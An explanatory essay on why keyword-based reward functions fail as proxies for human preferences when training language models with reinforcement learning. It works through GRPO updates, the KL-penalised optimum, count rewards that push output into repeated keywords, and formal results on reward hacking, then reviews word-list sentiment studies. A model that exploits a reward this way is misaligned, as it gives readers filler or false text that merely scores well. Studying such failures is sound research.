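# Why keyword-based reward functions fail as stand-ins for human preferences in language model training

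## What a keyword-based reward is and how training uses it

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each next word or part of a word (a token) from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Developers first fit those probabilities to a very large body of writing. Many then adjust the model by reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, some procedure gives each reply a number, and the training software shifts the probabilities towards replies with higher numbers. That number is the reward. Developers usually want it to stand for how good a human reader would find the reply, but readers are slow and expensive to ask, so they look for something easier to measure. A keyword-based reward is about as easy as it gets. A short program checks which listed words a text contains and adds up weights that a person has set by hand:

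```python
def reward(text):
    text = text.lower()
    score = 0
    if "exciting" in text:
        score += 1
    if "boring" in text:
        score -= 1
    return score
```

This function is a presence reward because it counts a word only once, however often the word appears. Replacing its last six lines with `return text.count("exciting") - text.count("boring")` turns it into a count reward, which scores every occurrence.

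The example is a teaching illustration, not a laboratory's actual recipe, though similar working code exists. The closest match is in *Reward Interface*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning framework siirl. A sample function labelled "Keyword-based reward" adds 0.3 for each of "because", "therefore" and "thus" that appears in a model's solution, adds 0.4 if the solution is between 50 and 200 words long, and caps the total at 1. The function receives the correct answer but doesn't use it. A wrong solution of sixty words with one "because" and one "therefore" gets full marks, while a right one of ten words with none of the keywords gets zero. The sample is only meant to show users how to plug in their own function, and the page's main example does compare answers.

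The exciting/boring code deducts a point if a text contains the string "boring", even inside "neighboring", and it rewards "exciting" even inside "unexciting". (siirl's function likewise finds "thus" in "enthusiasm". Matching only whole words would fix this.) People often describe the rule as "add points for exciting text, deduct points for boring text", but that is a different rule. To apply it, somebody or something has to judge whether a text is boring, and the author wrote a word list in the hope of avoiding that judgement. The *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide* from Unsloth, which makes model-training software, contains a similar rule: "If the answer sounds too robotic, deduct 3 points." A string search could not apply this rule. Unsloth tells the user to give it to a language model such as ChatGPT, which then judges the answer.

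### Why people write such rules

A proxy is a measurable score that takes the place of the thing somebody wants. Every reward for open-ended writing is a proxy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" even when it comes from human judgements.

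Human judgements usually enter training through a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of texts to predict which text they would prefer. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that comparisons are used because nobody can write human preferences down as a clearly defined function, while telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But comparisons are expensive, and Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor. A typical contract delivers over six weeks, and he expects teams to discard a substantial part of the early batches because of poor quality.

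By comparison, a keyword reward can be written in ten lines of Python. It needs no labels or second neural network, and it adds almost nothing to the running time. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that one small experiment with a keyword reward cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes. That figure covers training a one-billion-parameter model, while Lambert's covers data for much larger projects, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter to a student or a small team.

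Keyword rewards are also more transparent. Lecture slides from PEARLS Lab, a university research group, list difficulty of debugging as a drawback of learned reward models, because when a policy finds a way to exploit one, the developers can't tell why. With a keyword function, they can find the reason by reading the function. Prime Intellect's researchers chose a keyword for their experiments for this transparency, since checking whether a word is in a response requires no judgement.

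The blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) goes further and describes simple programmed checks as hard to game, though it allows that they can still push a system towards unwanted behaviour. This is fair for the post's own task, where the reward function compares the dates and provinces a model has extracted from press releases with an answer key, so a high score is nearly the same thing as a good answer. A word list used to measure liveliness also takes little computation, but its score is less closely tied to the goal.

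### Four replies about a railway museum

Suppose a visitor asks a model for a two-sentence recommendation of the local railway museum, which is open from ten to five every day except Monday, runs a 1911 tank engine, and lets children pull the levers in an old signal box. The model writes four replies.

- **A:** "The museum's 1911 tank engine still runs, and on Saturdays you can ride behind it for half a mile. Doors open at ten and close at five, every day but Monday."
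- **B:** "This exciting museum has something for everyone and makes a great day out. It stays open until nine every evening."
- **C:** "Exciting trains, exciting engines, exciting carriages, exciting rides! An exciting museum."
- **D:** "Children can pull the levers in the old signal box, and they are never boring company there. Come on any day but Monday."

| Reply | Presence reward | Count reward | A reader's order |
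|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, specific | 0 | 0 | 1st |
| B: generic, false hours | +1 | +1 | 3rd |
| C: "exciting" five times | +1 | +5 | 4th |
| D: accurate, "never boring" | −1 | −1 | 2nd |

The last column is a judgement, and readers could reasonably disagree with it. Some would put C above B, because C is merely useless while B sends people to a locked door. Either way, readers would rank both accurate replies above the other two, and both reward functions rank them below. Of the six pairs, the count reward orders one as the last column does (A over D) and reverses the other five. The presence reward also gets that pair right, but it gets four wrong and ties B with C. A parent with small children might well prefer D to A, and the count reward's order is then the exact reverse of that parent's.

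This happens because the score depends only on how many times "exciting" and "boring" occur or, for the presence reward, on whether each word occurs at all.

The most serious omission is that the function doesn't check whether a reply is true. B would still score +1 if its closing time were corrected from nine to five. The function also can't check relevance to the prompt, because it receives only the reply. B's first sentence would earn its point even as an answer to a question about income tax. Hugging Face's version 0.22.1 documentation for GRPO Trainer, a widely used training tool, includes a sample function that rewards length and, according to a comment in the code, does not use the prompts. The test prompts are "The sky is" and "The sun is", the completions are "blue" and "in the sky", and the scores are 2 and 4.

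The function ignores negation, so D loses a point for "boring" even though D negates the word, and "not at all exciting" would gain one. It also ignores word order, so B would score the same with its words in alphabetical order. Specific details don't affect the score either. A gets no points for the engine, its date or the half-mile ride, and "something for everyone" isn't penalized even though it would suit an aquarium equally well. The score also can't reflect how well a sentence suits its reader, because the function has no input identifying the reader, and a retired engine driver and a parent with a toddler want different sentences about the same museum.

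An author can fix some of these failures by adding rules. A bonus for the phrase "never boring" would fix the problem with D, but not with a reply that says "hardly boring" or "far from boring". The PEARLS Lab slides describe the same problem with older hand-written measures of text quality in general, which need many bespoke rules and do not scale. Truth and relevance are harder to check than negation because the reply does not contain the information needed to judge them. A longer general-purpose list still would not contain the museum's opening hours. An author can write a separate list for each prompt, as in Unsloth's example of an email assistant that earns a point for a required keyword and another for the recipient's name, but there the word is itself part of what the user asked for.

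### One training step

Reinforcement learning treats the model under training as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the replies it could give to a prompt. Training changes that distribution a little at a time. One common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets out its steps. The policy writes a group of replies to each prompt in a batch, and the reward function scores every reply. The software then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the reply stands above or below its own group:

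advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next step begins with fresh replies from the slightly changed model. Unsloth advises users to wait for at least 300 such steps before expecting the reward to increase.

If the four museum replies form the group, the presence rewards 0, 1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.83. The count rewards 0, 1, 5 and −1 have a mean of 1.25 and a population standard deviation of 2.28.

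| Reply | Advantage, presence reward | Advantage, count reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| B | +0.90 | −0.11 |
| C | +0.90 | +1.65 |
| D | −1.51 | −0.99 |

Reply A contains neither listed word and scores zero, but the update still makes it less likely under both rewards because zero is below the average for these replies. Under the count reward, B also scores slightly below average, so C is the only reply that the update makes more likely.

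Each reply has a single advantage, and the update applies it to every token in that reply. Under the presence reward, the update therefore gives the false words "until nine every evening" in B the same upward push as "exciting", and it pushes down D's correct advice about Mondays along with "boring". Some of this evens out over many groups, since true and false opening hours will both appear beside "exciting", but the reward still doesn't favour the true ones.

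In the opposite case, no reply in the group contains either word. All four replies then score zero, so none is above or below the mean, and the keyword function provides no training signal for that prompt. Hugging Face's software logs the share of samples in groups where every reply has the same reward.

Without any further constraint, this procedure would keep favouring whatever scores highest, however strange the text became. The PEARLS Lab slides illustrate this with a score for positive sentiment, which is similar to the keyword rule. The task is to continue a film review as positively as possible from the opening "I loved the book but really hated the movie". In the continuation the lecturer wants, the reviewer slowly warms to the film. The continuation that exploits the score is "Amaze brilliant great yay 10/10". Getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score is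 called reward hacking.

The standard way to restrain the policy uses a second copy of the model, the reference model, which stays as it was before reward training. The software compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled text, uses them to estimate how far apart the two distributions are (their Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the training objective. This deduction is the KL penalty, and its weight is β; a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. PEARLS Lab's slides call it a "naturalness penalty", and the name fits because the penalty discourages unnatural text but doesn't check facts. It penalises C heavily, because an ordinary language model almost never writes "exciting" five times in eleven words. It penalises B much less, because the reference model could easily have written the same bland praise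 and plausible closing time, whether or not the museum is really open at nine.

Not every set-up uses the KL penalty. According to a chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train on human preferences still used it as of 2026. Hugging Face's GRPO software sets β to zero by default because several recent studies, including work on reasoning models, found that the penalty is not essential for GRPO. Someone who uses the exciting/boring function with that software's default settings is therefore training without a KL penalty.

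## What the mathematics says about rewarding a word

When training does include a KL penalty, simple algebra gives the best possible policy under the combined objective. For a given prompt, let a(x) be the probability that the reference model writes the text x, π(x) the probability that the policy writes it, and r(x) its reward. Training tries to maximise

average, over texts x drawn from π, of [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / a(x) ) ]

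The average of log(π(x)/a(x)) is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so this is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that the maximum over all distributions is

t(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here exp(y) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power y, and Z is the sum of a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by a factor that depends only on the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

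The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives log t(x) = log a(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Putting this into the KL divergence of π from t, which is the average of log(π(x)/t(x)), gives

KL divergence of π from t = log Z − objective/β

Z doesn't depend on π, so any change to π that raises the objective lowers this divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = t. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

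Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z:

t(x) / t(y) = [ a(x) / a(y) ] · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

Two texts with the same reward therefore keep exactly the relative probabilities they had before training.

### One point for "exciting"

Take a presence reward that gives one point to any reply containing "exciting", and let p be the probability that the reference model's reply contains it. The optimum multiplies the probability of every such reply by exp(1/β) and leaves the others alone before rescaling. The word's new probability is

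p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

Realistic values of p are small. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, list how often GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produced various words before any reward training. "US" appeared in about 7 texts in 1,000, "amazing" in 1 in 1,000, and "amusing" in 6 in 100,000. Putting those frequencies into the formula gives these probabilities at the optimum:

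| β | "US" (p = 0.007) | "amazing" (p = 0.001) | "amusing" (p = 0.00006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of replies containing a word like "amazing" from about one in eight to nearly all. The change is abrupt because the reward and the penalty are both roughly fixed amounts. Always including a word of base probability p adds one point of reward and produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 6.9 for p = 0.001. The penalty is β times 6.9, so it equals the reward when β is about 0.145. As β falls past that value, the model goes from mostly omitting the word to mostly including it.

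The table's figures are for the plain objective. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. A reward that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the division makes the reward about twice as strong or more. For a rare word, the standard deviation is smaller and the reward is strengthened further. A given β therefore restrains a GRPO run less than it would under the plain objective.

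### Why the reward can't sort the replies that contain the word

Reply B about the railway museum has the same presence reward as a version with the correct closing time. If the reference model was twice as likely to write the false version as the true one, the optimal policy is too, at every value of β. The same applies to any two replies that both contain the word or both lack it, even if one is dull and the other lively, or one is relevant and the other irrelevant. Any preference for the better reply within each group comes from the reference model.

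Average quality can still change, because the reward moves probability from one group to the other. Let Q₁ be readers' average rating of the reference model's replies that contain the word, Q₀ their average rating of those that don't, and P the word's probability after training. The average rating after training is then

P · Q₁ + (1 − P) · Q₀

Suppose that on a ten-point scale Q₁ is 6.5 and Q₀ is 6.0. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the average from 6.00 to 6.48. If Q₁ were 5.5 instead, the average would fall to 5.52. A presence reward therefore helps if the word happens to go with better replies, though it can never raise the average above Q₁. The sign and size of the difference between Q₁ and Q₀ depend on readers, so we can't determine them by algebra alone.

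As β shrinks towards zero, P approaches 1 and the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to replies that contain the word. Khalifa and colleagues derive this restricted distribution as the closest to the original model among those that always include the word, and use it as an explicit training target. When β is exactly zero, however, every policy that always includes the word gets the maximum score, so the restricted reference model scores no higher than a policy that endlessly repeats one bad sentence containing "exciting". Khalifa and colleagues likewise call full compliance trivial if quality and diversity don't matter, since generating a single suitable sentence achieves it.

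The theorem's maximum ranges over all distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. For a restricted family of models, Korbak and colleagues prove only that the best member is the one with the smallest KL divergence from t, and that member may give up much of the variety in t. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the previous one. With 0/1 rewards and a weak enough penalty, nearly every output earned the reward, but the outputs became much less diverse and the trained policy ended far from the ideal target. This happened with all eight random base models. Another bigram policy was much closer to the target, but only 43% of its outputs earned the reward. The size of the effect may differ in a large language model, which is far more flexible than a bigram model. Still, the theorem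 guarantees that relative probabilities are preserved only at the ideal optimum, so a trained model may drop many acceptable "exciting" replies in favour of a few. Since the reward doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones, there is no reason to expect the remaining replies to be the best.

### Taking a point off for "boring"

A deduction works the same way with the sign reversed. The optimum multiplies the probability of any reply containing "boring" by exp(−1/β), which is about 0.00005 at β = 0.1, and rescaling then raises the probability of every other reply by a common factor. If replies containing "boring" had a total probability of 0.001, that factor is at most 1/0.999, so every other reply becomes about 0.1% more likely. The percentage increase is the same for lively replies, flat ones, and ones that call the museum dull.

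The effect is easier to see where "boring" is a natural word to use. Suppose a user asks for a one-line verdict on a slow film, and the reference model's line contains "boring" 40% of the time, "dull" 20%, "tedious" 10%, and none of these 30%. At β = 0.1, "boring" almost disappears, "dull" rises to 33%, "tedious" to 17%, and lines with none of these words to 50%. The model now criticises the film with a synonym half the time. Adding "dull" and "tedious" to the list would shift their probability to the remaining responses, including those that say "slow" or "I fell asleep".

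### One point for every "exciting"

A count reward gives a reply one point for each occurrence of the word, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a reply with n occurrences by exp(n/β). Whether that leads to a few extra uses or a page of them depends on how fast the reference model's probability falls as n grows.

A simplified model gives a clear answer. Suppose that after each "exciting" the reference model writes the word again with probability q, and otherwise ends the reply. A reply that starts with the word then contains n further copies with probability (1 − q) · qⁿ. Apart from a constant, the optimum gives it the weight

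(q · exp(1/β))ⁿ

If q · exp(1/β) is below 1, longer runs remain rarer than shorter ones, though the reward makes them somewhat more common. If it is above 1, every additional copy makes a reply more probable. The threshold is q = exp(−1/β), which is 0.37 at β = 1, 0.0067 at β = 0.2, and about 0.00005 at β = 0.1. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, each copy multiplies the weight by 22. It adds β · log(1/q), or 0.69, to the penalty and 1 to the reward, for a net gain of 0.31. A presence reward gives that gain only once, while a count reward gives it for every copy.

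Without a length limit, there would be no best policy in this case. The weights sum to infinity, so Z doesn't exist, and a policy with longer runs always beats one with shorter runs. Real systems cap the length of replies, and that cap then determines the output. Each extra copy of the word multiplies the weight by 22, so about 95% of the probability falls on the run that fills the cap. Raising the cap from 100 words to 1,000 would make the typical reply ten times longer. A developer may have chosen the cap to save memory, without considering style.

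Adding a second, more sensible reward doesn't necessarily help. If a developer gives ten points for correct opening hours and one for each "exciting", repeating the word 100 times earns 100 points, while the correct hours add only ten. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a related example in which a proxy attaches a small reward to a useful intermediate step. The agent can collect that reward repeatedly, so it does best by staying at the intermediate step, even though the real goal carries a large reward.

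### Why a repeated word becomes likelier

So far q has been constant, but in real language models it tends to rise. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability it gave to each token of the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities almost steadily until they levelled off. Ordinary sentences reached high probabilities faster than strings of random tokens.

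That result concerns whole sentences, while the count reward concerns a word. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also studies smaller units. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The researchers then replaced all but a few tokens in each sentence with fresh random ones. A single shared token was still enough to start the effect. When they kept two adjacent tokens, several repetitions raised the probability from about 0 to 0.4. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that the more often researchers inserted the ordinary word "purple" into a conversation, the more the speech models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

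The most likely reason is that human writing has the same property in a milder form. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. An article about a glacier repeats the word "glacier", and a model trained to predict such articles learns to predict the repetition. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, also traced repetitive output to repetition in the training text, and found that models amplified it more than tenfold. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations of this kind with those that attribute repetition to copying circuits inside the trained network. The analysis of the count reward holds under either kind of explanation, because q rises in both cases.

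Suppose the probability of another "exciting" is 0.001 after the first, 0.01 after the second, 0.1 after the third, and 0.5 after every later one. At β = 0.2, a constant q of 0.001 would be safely below the dividing line. With the rising values, a reply with two copies has 0.15 times the weight of a reply with one, and a reply with three has 0.20 times that weight. But a reply with four copies has 1.6 times the weight of a reply with one, a reply with five has 121 times, and each further copy multiplies the weight by 74. The KL penalty for the second copy is 1.38, more than the one point of reward it adds, but the penalty for the fifth is only 0.14. The heavy penalty on reply C comes mainly from its first few uses of the word, and each new use would add little to it if the reply went on in the same way.

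Very few repeats in the training data can produce such a rise. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop. The trained model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had started looping, the probability that it would continue to loop moved towards 1.

It is not known how steeply q would rise for "exciting" in a current chat model. Li and colleagues found that larger models repeat themselves less, though the improvement shrinks beyond 6.7 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on instructions and answers with little repetition, the share of repeated word pairs in its output fell from 48% to 15%. Developers usually start reward training from a model with some tuning of this kind, so its early values of q may be low. Li and colleagues also had their models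 pick the most probable token every time, which encourages repetition, whereas reinforcement learning samples tokens according to their probabilities.

The simplified model allows only unbroken runs, while a real model could put "exciting" into each of ten grammatical sentences, for a smaller penalty than a run of ten in a row. A different simplification treats every word of a reply as an independent draw. The presence formula then applies to each position separately, and there is no sharp dividing line. A word that appears in one 40-word reply in 1,000 has a probability of about 0.000025 at each position. At β = 0.1 the count reward raises this to 0.36, or about fourteen uses of "exciting" per reply, even with no tendency to repeat the word. So heavy use of the word at low β doesn't depend on the run model, although its exact form does.

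Neither calculation shows whether training reaches the optimum, or how. Training can reinforce only what the policy writes. In the rising example, replies with two or three copies are worse than replies with one, so a policy that never writes four could stay at one for a long time.

### Proxies that omit something people value

The calculations above concern one kind of reward, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies incomplete proxies in general. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted attribute further, use the freed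 resources to increase one in the proxy, and raise its score.

Their example is a recommendation system whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the designers optimise only ad revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it began. Optimising any other two attributes eventually leads to the same loss.

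A second theorem shows that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first, stated loosely, is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns in each attribute can ensure this, given some further technical assumptions. The second is that the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough.

A count reward with no KL penalty fits the first argument well. Its score rises with every "exciting", the length cap is the resource limit, and each copy takes space that could have held the opening hours. The highest-scoring reply just repeats "exciting" up to the cap. Readers don't value a fifth "exciting" for its own sake, which breaks one of the argument's assumptions. That makes the keyword a worse proxy than the ones in the theorem, because increasing those at least gives people more of something they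 want.

The argument doesn't carry over to a presence reward, because the theorem requires a score that keeps rising and this one stops at 1. Once the word is in, making the rest of the reply worse earns nothing. Falsehood also differs from lost detail because it frees no room. "Until nine" is as long as "until five", so a model gains nothing under either reward by giving the false time. The second theorem doesn't apply even to a count reward. There are finitely many replies below a given length, so one of them is the worst and the loss is limited, though it may still matter to the reader.

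Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a well-chosen incomplete proxy is safe if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. The KL penalty is a looser version of this constraint, because it doesn't hold the accuracy of any particular reply constant.

### When a proxy can't go wrong

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because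 it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

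The museum replies show why the condition is so strict when policies can choose replies at random. Suppose one policy writes the corrected version of B 99% of the time and the accurate reply A, which doesn't contain "exciting", the other 1%. A second policy always writes B with the false hours. The presence reward averages 0.99 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so the second ranks higher even though it always gives the wrong hours. The same construction works whenever two replies have equal scores and readers prefer one of them. For replies to a single prompt, a reward ranks all policies as readers do only if each reply's score equals its value to readers, up to a change of scale and starting point. A presence reward has only two possible scores, so all replies with the word would have to be equally good. A reward based on a longer word list has more possible scores but must meet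 the same requirement.

The theorem requires a finite problem and a set of policies that contains an open set. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length cap meets the first condition. The set of all policies that give every token some probability meets the second, but the set that one network can represent probably doesn't, because the network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts. For finite sets of policies, a second theorem guarantees that some useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, requiring that the policies not all lie along a single line when one plots how often each visits every state and action. The guarantee doesn't extend to the reward based on the "exciting" list, which is hackable if a network can learn one policy that nearly always writes A and another that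 nearly always writes B.

Skalse and colleagues caution, however, that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what a developer would worry about. A proxy that correlates with true reward on a base policy's behaviour counts as hackable if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

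If the base policy is the reference model, a presence reward correlates positively with readers' ratings exactly when Q₁ is greater than Q₀. By the formula given earlier, the KL-penalised optimum then has a higher average rating than the reference model, so the presence reward passes a version of the test that keeps the penalty. Without the penalty it can fail, because always writing the false version of B is also optimal. A count reward can fail even with the penalty. Almost all of the reference model's replies use "exciting" at most once, so the correlation reflects the difference between zero uses and one. At low β, however, the optimum consists of replies that use the word as many times as the length cap allows.

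## How well word lists predict human judgements

A presence reward for "exciting" raises average quality only if readers prefer the replies that contain the word to those that don't. A researcher can check this without training a model by taking texts that people have already judged, scoring them with a word list, and counting how often the scores agree with the judgements.

### Three word lists for film reviews

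Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, tested word lists on film reviews from an internet newsgroup. They kept reviews that included a star rating or numerical score, used the ratings to sort them into positive and negative, and randomly selected 700 of each, so guessing would be right half the time. Two computer science graduate students independently chose words they thought would indicate a positive or negative review. A simple program counted each student's positive and negative words in a review and went with the larger count. The researchers also made their own list after looking briefly at word frequencies in the whole collection, including the reviews used for testing.

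| List | Positive words | Negative words | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | dazzling, brilliant, phenomenal, excellent, fantastic | suck, terrible, awful, unwatchable, hideous | 58% | 75% |
| Student 2 | gripping, mesmerizing, riveting, spectacular, cool, awesome, thrilling, badass, excellent, moving, exciting | bad, cliched, sucks, boring, stupid, slow | 64% | 39% |
| Researchers | love, wonderful, best, great, superb, still, beautiful | bad, worst, stupid, waste, boring, ?, ! | 69% | 16% |

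Student 2's list includes both words from the exciting/boring reward and fifteen others, but it still gets more than a third of the reviews wrong.

Even that figure overstates how well the list predicted judgements. A tie means that the positive and negative counts were equal, usually because both were zero, and the researchers broke ties in whichever way gave the lists their best accuracy. Labelling all tied reviews positive or all negative, whichever is more accurate, gets at least half of them right. For Student 2, ties therefore contributed at least 19.5 of the 64 percentage points, and the list was right about at most 73% of the reviews that were not tied. By the same arithmetic, the maximum for Student 1 is 82%. Student 1's stronger words may have been more reliable when they appeared, but three quarters of the reviews were tied.

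Ties would do more harm in training than they did in this test. A classifier can guess when the counts are equal, but GRPO learns only from differences between scores. Ties would probably also be more common, since a chatbot's reply may be much shorter than a newsgroup film review and contain little opinion.

The researchers' list was shorter than Student 2's but had far fewer ties, so length wasn't the main problem. Its accuracy on the reviews it separated was also at most about 73%, which suggests that most of its advantage came from using words that reviewers actually write. Some of them are hard to think of in advance. Pang and colleagues explain that the question mark turns up in sentences like "What was the director thinking?", and that "still" often introduces a grudging recommendation. "Boring" is on the list and "exciting" isn't, but the list had only seven places for positive words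 and was made after a cursory look at the data, so the omission is weak evidence that "exciting" is a bad indicator.

### Learning the words and weights from data

To find better weights for the students' words, the researchers used the words as input to machine-learning methods, but the results were no better, according to a footnote. The methods did much better when they could use every word or punctuation mark that appeared at least four times in the collection, 16,165 features in all. Each of three standard methods learned from two thirds of the reviews and predicted the remaining third, rotating until every third had been predicted.

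| Input to the classifier | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each of 16,165 words occurs | 78.7% | not run | 72.8% |
| Whether each of the same words occurs | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| Whether each of 2,633 adjectives occurs | 77.0% | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| Whether each of the 2,633 commonest words occurs | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.4% |

These classifiers still ignore word order almost entirely, so their results show that the words in a review contain a good deal of information about the reviewer's opinion. But the classifiers learned their weights from hundreds of labelled reviews, and people use keyword rewards largely to avoid collecting labels.

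The top two rows show that both methods predicted better when they ignored repetitions, with the support vector machine improving by ten points. Pang and colleagues note that earlier work on sorting documents by topic had found the opposite, and they guess that a topic word tends to recur while an opinion word need not. Unlike a presence reward, a count reward gives credit for repetitions, which made predictions worse in these reviews.

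The students had chosen almost nothing but adjectives. Under all three methods, adjectives predicted less well than an equal number of words picked only because they were common.

The researchers marked every word between a negation such as "not" and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" in "not very good" became a separate feature. Removing the marks reduced accuracy only negligibly on average. When thousands of words contribute to a decision, one misread word rarely changes it. But with a two-word list, a single "never boring" can decide the whole score, as it did for one of the museum replies.

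The errors that remained were harder to fix. "How could anyone sit through this movie?" contains no negative word. Other reviewers built up an expectation and then overturned it. One wrote that a film "should be brilliant", praised its plot and cast, and then said that it "can't hold up". Another called a Spice Girls film awful and its plot terrible but loved it anyway. Student 1's list gets both passages backwards, because "brilliant" is on its positive side and "awful" and "terrible" are on its negative side. A longer list wouldn't help much, because the misleading words have their usual meanings and the reader needs to know which part of the review gives the overall verdict.

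### The same words in other subjects

Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, classified reviews without writing a word list. His program extracted two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb from 410 consumer reviews, then used the AltaVista search engine to count how often each phrase appeared near "excellent" and near "poor". A phrase's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second, adjusted for how common the two reference words are. If a review's average score was positive, the program predicted that the reviewer recommended the product. Turney used phrases because the same adjective can be positive or negative depending on what it describes. For example, "unpredictable" is a criticism of a car's steering but may be praise for a plot.

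The method classified about 74% of the reviews correctly, against 59% for always guessing "recommended". Its accuracy was 84% for cars, 80% for banks, 71% for travel destinations and 66% for films. The film result is close to those of the hand-written lists above, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the reviews were different.

Film reviews were hard to classify because they describe what happens in the film as well as how good it is. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised an actor for making his character seem "even more evil". "More evil" scored −4.4, and the program predicted that the reviewer hadn't recommended the film. In a negative review of *Pearl Harbor*, the "blue skies" from which the bombers came raised the film's score. Turney tried adding a constant to every film's score to offset the unpleasant scenes, but accuracy didn't improve, presumably because bad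 films have pleasant scenes too. He suggests that a holiday with good beaches isn't necessarily good, whereas a car with good parts usually is. A keyword score adds up the parts of a text, so it probably does worst on writing whose quality depends on how the parts fit together.

A word list can also fail when a field uses its words in a different sense. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) examined 50,115 annual reports by American companies. Finance researchers had been measuring the tone of such documents with a Harvard list of negative words built for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald judged that 73.8% of the "negative" words it counted were not negative in finance. These included "tax", "costs", "capital" and "vice", which usually came from "vice-president". In one mining company's report, "mine" alone made up more than a quarter of the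 count. Such errors can bias a study as well as add noise. Because "mine" and "cancer" also identify mining and pharmaceutical companies, a study could mistake a difference between industries for a difference in tone.

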